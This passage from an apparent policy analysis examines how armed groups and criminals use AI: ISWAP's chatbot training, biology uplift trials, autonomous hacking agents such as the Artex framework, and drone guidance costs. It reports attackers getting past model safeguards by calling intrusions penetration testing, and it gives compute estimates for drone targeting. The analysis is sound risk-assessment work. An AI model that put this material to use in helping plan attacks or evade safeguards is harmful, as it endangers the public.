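JAS makes it less convincing to explain this as an exception, since JAS isn't part of Islamic State and found training elsewhere. Juelich infers that other Islamic State affiliates have probably received similar instruction, because the movement shares technical skills across its provinces. That is plausible, and the December article's subtitle calls Boko Haram "just the start", but the evidence for the other affiliates is much thinner than for ISWAP.

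The older view is also biased towards what researchers can see, since groups have good reason to publicise videos and hide conversations about explosives. Juelich thinks people often mistake AI for an extension of social media. Daniel Byman, the terrorism scholar who hosted the podcast, noted that many of the experts had previously studied terrorist groups' use of social media, and thought this shaped what they looked for. Wells's finding that terrorists' use of AI was still ad hoc in 2025 may therefore be accurate about public cases but miss some of the most organised users.

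Armed groups probably use AI privately in their operations more than the public record suggests, especially groups with Islamic State contacts and a secure base. ISWAP apparently benefited from trainers who demonstrated the tools and helped when the tools failed, which fits Horowitz's finding that links between groups helped suicide bombing to spread.

Bacon sees the big unanswered question as how AI will affect groups that have yet to form. A new insurgency could build its training and planning around AI from the start, whereas an established one fits AI into its existing habits. Nobody yet knows whether the new group would develop its capabilities faster. Juelich wants security agencies to trace which groups are receiving AI training, and from whom.

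## What AI advice changes in planning a physical attack

Boko Haram's AI units asked chatbots about almost everything they did, from identifying captured weapons to working out why an assault had failed. A model that can answer questions in text but can't act is much more useful for some of these tasks than for others.

### Where advice helps in an operation

Most planned attacks go through roughly seven stages, though groups often skip some or return to them.

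| Stage | What a text adviser can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an aim | Set out options and likely reactions | Know what the group's supporters will tolerate |
| Gathering information | Search, translate and summarise quickly | Find out what nobody has written down |
| Planning | Put tasks in order and point out gaps | Check the plan against conditions on the ground |
| Acquiring materials and people | Explain unfamiliar terms | Obtain anything, or make a recruit trustworthy |
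| Rehearsing | Comment on a description of how practice went | Give anybody a practised hand |
| Acting | Answer a question, if there is time and a connection | Keep people calm, or do the work for them |
| Learning afterwards | Compare accounts and suggest explanations | Make survivors honest about their mistakes |

The biggest savings of time come in gathering information and planning. GAO's testers, for example, got plans within hours that would otherwise have taken weeks or months. But the other stages take as long as before, so the whole operation speeds up much less:

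new length = old length × (1 − f + f/s)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operation takes 20 weeks, five of them for research and planning, and that AI cuts those five weeks to a day. The operation then takes just over 15 weeks, and would still take 15 if research and planning took no time at all. A group that did nothing else could carry out about 3.4 operations a year instead of 2.6.

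AI attracts plotters for reasons besides speed. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counted at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, 2026). In the 2025 plots that Small Wars Journal describes, people also had AI create pictures of what they had in mind and refined their tactics in conversation with it.

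AI lets attack planners ask follow-up questions without involving another person. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that a manual can't answer such questions and a human mentor might expose the plot.

A model can also catch some mistakes, such as a plan that needs the same person in two places at once, but not a false belief the user holds about the world but has never mentioned. It may add errors of its own.

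### Attempts, success and severity

Kempkey and colleagues use a standard risk formula to combine these effects:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often armed groups or individuals attempt an attack. The success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is how much harm a successful attack does. The formula works for any kind of attack, but Kempkey and colleagues apply it to catastrophic terrorism, which is rare and extremely destructive. They judged how likely AI-assisted planning is to raise each factor, now and as AI improves.

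| Factor | Chance of a rise in the near term | Chance of a rise as AI advances | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable | More people can get guidance, but they still need a motive and an organisation |
| Success rate | Realistic possibility | Likely or probable | Plans improve, but people still have to carry them out |
| Severity | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Materials, construction and secrecy remain difficult |

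The wording comes from a British intelligence scale, on which "realistic possibility" means about a 40% to 50% chance and "likely or probable" means 55% to 75%. Kempkey and colleagues have moderate confidence in these judgements. Their forecasts for later years depend on AI agents that can do more than advise. Such agents can already run some laboratory experiments with robotic equipment, but they can't get past checks on buyers or physically put anything in place.

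Kempkey and colleagues warn that they judge only the direction of each change in the table, not its size. A "likely" rise in the success rate could mean an increase from 20% to 21%. The judgements also assume that armed groups can get sufficiently capable models, which is true at least of models used for advice.

Small changes still add up, because the factors multiply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a set of groups makes ten attempts a year, 20% of them succeed and each success kills five people:

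- without AI: 10 × 0.20 × 5 = 10 deaths a year
- with AI: 12 × 0.25 × 5 = 15 deaths a year

Attempts have risen by a fifth and the success rate by a quarter, which together raise deaths by half. If each successful attack also killed 10% more people, total deaths would be 16.5 rather than 15.

This calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because it assumes that the two extra attempts are as likely to succeed as the other ten. People who attempt an attack only because a chatbot encouraged or equipped them are likely to be less capable. If the original ten attempts succeed 25% of the time and the two new ones only 5% of the time, the total is 13 deaths, a rise of 30%.

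Combat experience may raise the success rate of attacks more reliably than AI advice does, since veterans have practice acting under fire. Kempkey and colleagues are more confident about the effect of skills that fighters bring back from conflict zones than about the effect of AI. They think these skills are already likely to make catastrophic attempts more successful. They cite the political scientist Thomas Hegghammer, who found that at most one in nine Western jihadists who fought abroad came home and joined a plot, but that plots including these veterans were more likely to kill people.

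### Aum Shinrikyo and the limits of written knowledge

The chatbot lacks the veteran's tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice. The clearest example of its importance is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in the 1980s that came to believe it should bring about the apocalypse. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology.

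*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. Members released the agents they made in public several times, but apparently never hurt anyone outside the cult. The cult got further with chemical weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, concludes that even a rich group with real scientists produced weapons of mass disruption rather than mass destruction.

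Much of what outsiders know about these failures comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which is based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, thought hands-on skill explained much of the difference between the two programmes. A properly trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The head of the biological programme had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria.

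A model could help with that gap today. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, suggests that experts may use AI to move into neighbouring fields. A trained virologist who asked about bacteria would understand the answers and know which to doubt, so Aum's scientists might have benefited more from a chatbot than a beginner would.

A model could also have told the cult that its projects were unsound. Members were drawn to science fiction, lost interest quickly and began large-scale production without knowing whether they had anything dangerous. The leaders went ahead despite already having good evidence that they didn't. One product had no effect on test animals, and members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well. A chatbot's warning would have had to persuade Shoko Asahara, the cult's founder, whose whims set the programme's priorities.

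Other problems had little to do with advice. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that the police could trace a purchase, and so used worse starting material. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land deal. The cult took this as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities, though the police didn't know the facilities existed. AI advice can't make a suspicious purchase look innocent to a careful supplier or reveal what the police know.

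Bleek, who worked on the early part of Danzig's study, describes Aum's biological failure as overdetermined, because each obstacle had another behind it that was big enough to stop the cult. By this account, better advice on one step would only have brought Aum to the next obstacle. But Bleek also thinks that bungling did as much damage as the inherent difficulty of the work, and that a later group might be less inept. Chatbots are fairly good at catching elementary mistakes.

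Researchers disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is in general, partly because they use the term for different things. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: expert judgement that could be written down but usually isn't, muscle memory, and the know-how of a team whose members have learned to work together. A model may be able to supply the first kind, but not the other two.

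Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, also rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn simple manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one, whereas learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier but argue that governments shouldn't rely on a lack of basic skill to stop attackers. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs disagrees. It argues that instructions from one laboratory have to be adapted to the equipment, supplies and people in another, and that step-by-step help from AI leaves out much of what a person needs to know to do that.

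### Trials with novices

Controlled trials can test part of this disagreement. By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But it was unclear whether a beginner with the same model could use its answers in practice.

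*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far, run at the research organisation Active Site. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks resembling those needed to produce a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no teacher.

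Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, so AI made no significant difference to the main result. With so few successes, though, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if they were learning manual skills.

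Inexperience was only part of the reason for the failures. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. On one task, only 29 of the 77 people with AI used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect a new trial to find a larger benefit, though nobody has yet shown this with new participants in a laboratory.

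AI helps beginners far more when all the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. The models often did better alone than with a novice. A group that trains its members to use AI, as visitors from Islamic State trained ISWAP's members, might close some of that gap.

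Britain's AISI found a gain of similar size in planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan as those using only the internet. AISI also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with help from a model, a finding more worrying than Active Site's result.

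Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the newest trial. Before releasing Beam, the company tested whether the model gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning a dangerous biology project. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result, and no one tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

All these trials are better evidence about knowledge than about terrorism. Active Site gave participants equipment and supplies, and they didn't have to hide from the police, yet only nine of 153 finished the core tasks. An armed group would have to arrange all of that itself, but it could choose its most able members, let them work together and give them more than eight weeks.

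### Whether knowledge was the scarcest input

If most would-be attackers mainly lack expertise, easy access to AI advice could make them much more dangerous. Brent and McKelvey (2025) take this view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complicated chemical work to make an explosive, which suggests that a determined individual can acquire more practical skill than experts expect.

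The opposing view is that materials, reliable people and secrecy were always harder to get than information. Bomb-making manuals have been freely available for decades, as Kempkey and colleagues note, and no surge of sophisticated attacks has followed. The Combating Terrorism Center says al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has not yet shown a serious capability. Aum Shinrikyo failed despite having money, buildings and scientists.

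Neither side's examples settle the matter. Manuals are a poor guide to the effect of an adviser that answers questions, and Aum lacked much of the knowledge it needed. The cult also had less trouble keeping its work secret than it might have. After one release, neighbours complained about the smell and police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack almost two years later.

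A simple formula shows where the two views differ:

chance of success = chance of getting the knowledge right × chance of getting everything else right

The invented cases below show why the same adviser can have very different effects.

| Invented case | Knowledge, before and after AI | Everything else | Success, before and after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insurgency with its own specialists plans a familiar kind of attack | 90%, then 95% | 50% | 45%, then 47.5% |
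| A novice plans an attack alone | 20%, then 60% | 20% | 4%, then 12% |
| A group tries to make a mass-casualty weapon for the first time | 5%, then 25% | 1% | 0.05%, then 0.25% |

The insurgency gains little because it already knew most of what it needed. The novice becomes three times as likely to succeed, but still usually fails. In the last case, AI raises the chance of success fivefold, to one in 400. Whether people stress the fivefold increase or the 399 failures depends on whether they think knowledge is the scarcest input. Since a mass-casualty weapon could kill thousands, even a one in 400 chance may deserve more attention than the insurgency's small improvement.

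Forecasters roughly estimated that human-caused disease outbreaks would be about twice as likely if a future trial like Active Site's found a fivefold benefit from AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. That is a large increase, but much less than fivefold, so the forecasters evidently expected other obstacles to remain.

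The second view fits the evidence better for active armed groups. They already have weapons and people who know how to use them, so AI mostly helps them get answers faster and make fewer avoidable mistakes. The first view is stronger for isolated individuals, and will become stronger for ambitious groups if the next laboratory trials show that current models help beginners finish the work, not just plan it.

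### Why most groups don't want mass killing

Few armed groups try to kill as many people as they can. Groups with close ties to local people depend on them for recruits, money and legitimacy, and Kempkey and colleagues point out that indiscriminate violence could turn these supporters away. Many groups also care more about winning a district than about causing a catastrophe. Even Boko Haram's leaders, who have killed large numbers of civilians, apparently disagreed about whether to release a biological weapon if they ever had one.

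AI advice does not directly remove these motives for restraint, which is one reason to expect the attempt rate to rise less than capability does. It could weaken the motives indirectly, since a group that needs fewer local helpers has less to lose by angering them. A chatbot can also replace a human specialist who might have refused to help, told the police or talked the others out of the attack.

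Aum had almost none of these restraints. It had no local community to protect, and its leaders believed that only members would survive the coming apocalypse. Its crimes escalated from hiding an accidental death to killing a member who wanted to leave, and then to attacking the public. Roughly a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the crimes, and their guilt in the earlier ones made it harder for them to back out of later ones.

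Such groups are rare, but nobody can reliably identify them in advance. The columnist David Ignatius, quoted by CNAS (2011), compared the danger to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

What a group wants also depends on what it thinks will work. After repeated failures with biological weapons, Asahara concluded that American warnings about them were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. A confident chatbot might have persuaded the cult to keep going, whether or not its advice was good. Bleek concludes from the cult's long run of failed attacks that the police should treat such failures as warnings of worse to come. If AI helps a group avoid early mistakes, the police will get fewer of those warnings.

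## Cyberattacks and drones, where software does part of the work

An AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack because the work takes place on computers, whereas a chatbot can only give advice about a bombing and people must do all the physical work. Drone attacks fall between the two, because people still have to obtain, arm and launch the drones, but a small image-recognition model can do some of the flying. With AI, both cyberattacks and drone attacks require fewer skilled people, whom many armed groups lack.

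### How an agent carries out an intrusion

A hacking agent combines a language model with ordinary software. The model proposes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next command. This cycle repeats until the agent reaches its goal or its budget is spent. A person sets the goal in everyday language and may have little to do after that.

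Hacking suits AI agents because they quickly get feedback on whether a step has worked. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI found that extra computation helps agents most when they can check their own work, for example by running code, and makes little difference when feedback is missing or late. A model that advises on a physical attack may never receive feedback on the result.

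Beginners have gained a lot from the shift from chatbots to agents. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people had eight hours to solve security puzzles using the leading chatbots of August 2025. Most novices failed the harder puzzles, and technical users, including some with a security background, also struggled with them. RAND says people without such expertise can now solve all of them, using agent software that is no harder to install than a coding assistant. It also notes that such puzzles measure only attack, not how much AI helps defenders.

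AISI's newest test was much closer to a real intrusion. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The network imitates a research company's, follows many recommended security practices, and has no deliberately planted weakness. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, succeeded in all 11 completed attempts at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

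AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks. It expects open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027. A group could then run such an agent without any company's safeguards.

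### The attacks of autumn 2026

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes a program that attackers have used since at least August. Its developer released Artex for penetration testing, in which security staff break into a system with its owner's permission. It has no AI model of its own and works with whichever one the user connects. Some attackers have gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as administrator rights, in less than three hours.

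In South Korea, attackers looking for money used Artex to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. In another case they compromised customers of a cloud backup service. The FBI's alert first said this gave access to more than 2,250 connected customer accounts. The version in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, mentions only attempted sign-ins to those accounts, so the figure is a poor measure of the damage.

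The developer took the code down in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. Free attack software is as hard to withdraw as an open-weight model. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. Some panels may belong to legitimate testers, and the researchers couldn't count installations on private networks.

The FBI says Artex lets people with very little technical skill run several complex intrusions at once. It also found that attackers mostly connected it to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which are fairly capable, cheap and showed no obvious safeguards when a user described the work as penetration testing. These attackers evidently didn't need the best model available, because weakly protected targets are common enough for a cheap agent to find some.

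On 5 December the FBI called Artex one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks, in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). (Under an executive order, US agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) Targets since October have included government and law enforcement. Skinner adds in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) that CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, has responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

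### How new the attacks are

Martin quotes the NCSC's November assessment, which reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, as finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The NCSC also said the agents' tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker would have lacked. However, the agents were faster and cheaper than people working without them, and they searched more thoroughly and learned from failures immediately.

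Ordinary defences still work well against these attacks. The NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the agents generated so much suspicious activity that defenders could easily detect them. It warned that future tools might generate less. The FBI agrees that Artex is noisy but points out that an alert helps little if the attacker finishes before anyone can respond.

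The NCSC's comparison with a typical attacker understates what an armed group could gain, because these tools would give an insurgency without hackers abilities that a criminal gang with experienced hackers already has. RAND's findings support the FBI's view that the tools help such beginners, but neither shows that a beginner can make good use of what the agent steals.

A rise in AI-assisted attacks also doesn't necessarily mean a rise in attacks overall, because some attackers may have switched to AI for intrusions they would have attempted anyway. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that software companies were finding and fixing far more vulnerabilities, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

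### Criminals, states and political armed groups

Criminals and states account for most of the known cases. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes Artex's users as cybercriminals and nation-states. States are especially prominent in attacks on essential services. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed states were linked to about three-quarters of them. That leaves roughly 50 incidents for all other attackers, including any who did not use AI.

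The best-documented company case, the 2025 espionage campaign that used Anthropic's coding agent, also involved a state. Anthropic gave that campaign its maximum risk score of 100. It expects that, as hacking with AI becomes more common, the software attackers build around a model will be a better sign of the most dangerous users than their requests. Artex makes that sign less reliable, because a group can download such software instead of building it.

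Most cybercriminals aren't armed groups. A gang that steals bank data online uses no force and holds no territory. An armed cartel could hire or threaten cybercriminals, but the South Korean thefts are not evidence that one has done so.

There is very little public evidence on insurgents and terrorist organisations. Islamic State and al-Qaeda have shown interest by appealing for cyber experts, but there is no confirmed destructive cyberattack by a terrorist organisation, let alone one carried out by an AI agent.

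Investigators could be missing some cases. The FBI did not identify the groups behind the campaigns it described in its December notice, and an armed group using common software and a cheap model would look much like any other attacker. But a group that wanted to frighten the public would normally claim a successful attack, so investigators are more likely to have missed theft and spying than sabotage.

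Armed groups are most likely to take up these tools to raise money. CSIS expects AI to help terrorists raise funds mainly through fraud and deception, with forged documents, fake charities and convincing scams, but notes that terrorists are generally less capable than criminals who specialise in making money. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing what they want. An insurgency that wants to control a district has limited use for a hacked company network, unless it can sell the access or hold the data to ransom.

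### Drone attacks and how many involved AI

Armed groups' use of drones is much better documented. Kempkey and colleagues cite CSIS figures for drone attacks by Mexican cartels:

| Period | Recorded attacks | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 2021 | 107 | 8.9 |
| 2022 | 233 | 19.4 |
| January to June 2023 | 260 | 43.3 |

The cartels' monthly rate of attacks more than doubled between 2022 and the first half of 2023. At that rate they would have carried out 520 attacks in 2023, but the data stop in June and don't show whether the growth continued.

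More recent evidence concerns how widely drones have spread, not how often groups attack with them. In the ICRC's 2025 survey, 12% of groups, or about 45, had aerial weapons. According to July 2025 reports, Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating whether people linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones. If they did, the training could improve the cartels' attacks, but it can't explain growth that happened years earlier.

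CSIS reports that Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, used a drone in 2023 to drop a member into Punjab, and that videos from 2025 show its members practising the technique. *Leveling the Battlefield*, a student commentary by Tran, cites 440 documented cases of non-state groups using armed drones between 2016 and 2020, an average of 88 a year worldwide. Mexico's cartels alone carried out more than that in 2021, although the two counts may define a case differently.

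These totals don't separate drones that used AI from drones a person flew by remote control. Chatbots can't have caused the steepest part of the Mexican increase, because attacks rose from 5 to 107 before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that "human skill, not AI knowledge" has spread from war zones so far.

Writers sometimes use "AI-enabled" loosely. Tran says cartels have adopted AI-enabled drones, but the example given is a $5,000 aircraft that can carry about 35 pounds of drugs or weapons across a border, a task that requires no AI. An autopilot that follows a fixed route by satellite navigation isn't AI in the relevant sense either, because it doesn't recognise anything. The relevant change would be a drone that uses its camera to identify a target and steer towards it without a pilot.

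There is little verified evidence that armed groups have drones that guide themselves. CSIS says terrorists could use off-the-shelf image-analysis software to identify targets, but it cites no attack in which they did. A state sponsor might also do the difficult engineering and give a group the finished system. Outsiders would struggle to confirm either case from a video, because a drone flown by a skilled pilot can look much the same as one that guides itself.

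### Why drone guidance needs little compute

A model that steers a drone has a far narrower task than a frontier model. It only has to locate one kind of object in successive images, while ordinary flight software keeps the aircraft stable. A few million parameters can be enough for that, compared with the trillions in a model such as Kimi K3. Hobbyists' camera drones already use small models to keep a moving cyclist in the frame.

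Some round numbers show how little computation this takes. Suppose a small image-recognition model needs 10 billion operations to process an image, and has to process 30 images a second:

- running the model: 10¹⁰ × 30 = 3 × 10¹¹ operations a second

A small, low-power chip can run a drone's software on board, without an internet connection, because the software requires only about 1/3,300 of the peak speed of the data-centre chip used earlier to price training runs.

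Training is also cheap. Suppose the model learns from 100,000 images, goes through the set 100 times, and needs three times as much computation per image as it does in use:

- training the model: 10⁵ × 10² × 3 × 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

That is less than a billionth of the compute that went into Grok 4. At the same rental price and utilisation, it would take one chip about 15 minutes and cost about 50 cents. Most developers would start from a free model that can already recognise common objects, so they would need even less.

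The difficult parts are getting suitable images, finding people who can fit the software to an aircraft, and testing it repeatedly in bad light, dust and wind. A model that works well in a demonstration may follow the wrong vehicle in a real attack, and every test flight could attract attention.

Automated guidance would still help a group that overcame these problems. A drone that could steer itself at the end of its flight would need a less skilled pilot and be less vulnerable to jamming, but the group would need people to supply, arm and launch it.

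### What more compute would buy

Extra compute lets someone with a hacking agent attack more targets or keep trying for longer against a difficult one. If attempts cost the same and succeed independently, the expected number of successful intrusions is:

successes = (budget ÷ cost per attempt) × success rate

At AISI's median cost of $168 per attempt, a group with $1,680 could make ten attempts. If 2% of attempts against real networks succeeded, a figure chosen only for illustration, all ten would probably fail. With $168,000, the group could make a thousand attempts and expect about 20 successes without hiring more hackers. The same hundredfold increase in computing budget would do almost nothing for its drone attacks if it still had only ten drones.

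| | Hacking agent | Drone guidance |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Large and general-purpose | Small and built for one task |
| **Training compute** | Far beyond an armed group's means | Minutes on one rented chip |
| **Compute in use** | Grows with the number and length of attempts | One small chip per drone |
| **Effect of ten times more compute** | More targets, or longer attempts on hard ones | Almost none |
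| **Main remaining limits** | Well-maintained defences and people able to use the results | Aircraft, explosives, testing and trained people |

Compute is therefore a weak barrier to a single cyberattack, since even the ADF could afford $168. It matters mainly to a group that wants to make many attempts. Model quality matters too, since GPT-6.2 Astra beat the AISI network every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

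A company would notice a thousand intrusions through its hosted accounts more easily than a single one. But a drone with a small model on board sends no requests to an AI company, so account monitoring and cloud rules would not catch it.

### Defenders also automate

States are using AI to find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do. A British government trial called Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and later moved into live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security problems, some critical. Martin also reports plans for a £70 million centre to look for vulnerabilities across the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents. Together they will cost about $173 million, more than al-Shabaab is thought to raise in a year.

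But defenders can't use agents as freely as attackers can. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's Dave Chismon explains that an attacking agent can tell when a break-in has worked, but a defending agent often has no clear sign of success. A faulty repair can also shut down the network it was supposed to protect, whereas a failed attack may cost the attacker only a few dollars. A person therefore has to approve important changes, which slows the defence down.

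The NCSC nevertheless says in its annual report that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their systems and can monitor and change them. This and Chismon's warning can both be true if attackers gain more in the short term and defenders catch up as their tools improve. But the advantage depends on organisations using it, and security tests over the summer showed that many don't. In those tests, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

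Britain's plans are a poor guide to the countries where most insurgents fight. Governments such as Mali's and Somalia's have much less to spend on cyber defence, so their networks may be easier for a cheap agent to enter. But fewer essential services there depend on the internet, which limits the harm an intrusion can do.

Defenders also use AI against drones. According to CSIS, the war in Ukraine has accelerated its use to detect drones by sound and intercept them cheaply. The recognition software can be about as small as the attacking drone's, so an army doesn't need a frontier model either. But the army has to buy sensors and interceptors for every base and town it wants to protect, because an armed group can choose where to send its few drones.

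## The case for and against restricting large-scale compute

Neither a drone's guidance model nor a single AI-run intrusion needs much compute. Governments trying to limit AI's dangers have nevertheless focused much of their effort on controlling very large amounts of it. They designed these policies mainly to hold back China or to supervise the biggest AI companies, so any effect on armed groups is a by-product. The policies could still help if they delayed these groups' access to the most capable models or stopped them from using AI on a large scale.

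### Why regulators start with chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Unlike data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, a chip can only be in one place. Kembery quotes a 2024 paper in which Sastry and colleagues call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that a frontier data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to supply a buyer, and an inspector can count the chips.

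Only a few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Belfield notes that each item on the main international list of nuclear exports has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By that measure, AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear equipment.

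Compute also gives governments early warning. A developer knows the size of a training run before it starts, but learns what the model can do only after training, when someone could already steal it. Belfield therefore defends rules based on compute, while accepting that rules based on a model's abilities would be more direct.

Woodward and Rogoyski borrow a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that a state at the hub of a network can either cut others off or watch what passes through. A government can use export controls to cut buyers off and reporting requirements to watch the network. An armed group is unlikely to order chips in its own name, so a government has to watch before it can cut the group off.

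### Export controls on chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the Commerce Department sees a risk that buyers there will divert chips. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries, though exporters must report the sales.

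In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given 18 allies easy access to chips and capped imports by most other countries. It would also have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights. That control did not cover open-weight models, so it would not have stopped an armed group from downloading one.

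In December 2025 the Trump administration also let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips under a revenue-sharing arrangement, according to *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the government was still allowing such sales case by case a year later.

Congress may tighten the rules again through the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A senior Republican released the text on 8 December, and the House had not yet voted on it. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, quote a former White House official who says the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. It would also press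 US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. The measures have a good chance of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee has also backed them, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The EU licenses exports of goods with military uses under a common 2021 regulation. Europe's strongest source of influence is ASML's chipmaking equipment. China is mainly a target of chip controls, though it has its own export controls.

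### Tracking chips after they are sold

An export licence does little to control where a chip goes after it reaches its first buyer. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported that, in one case that month, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China.

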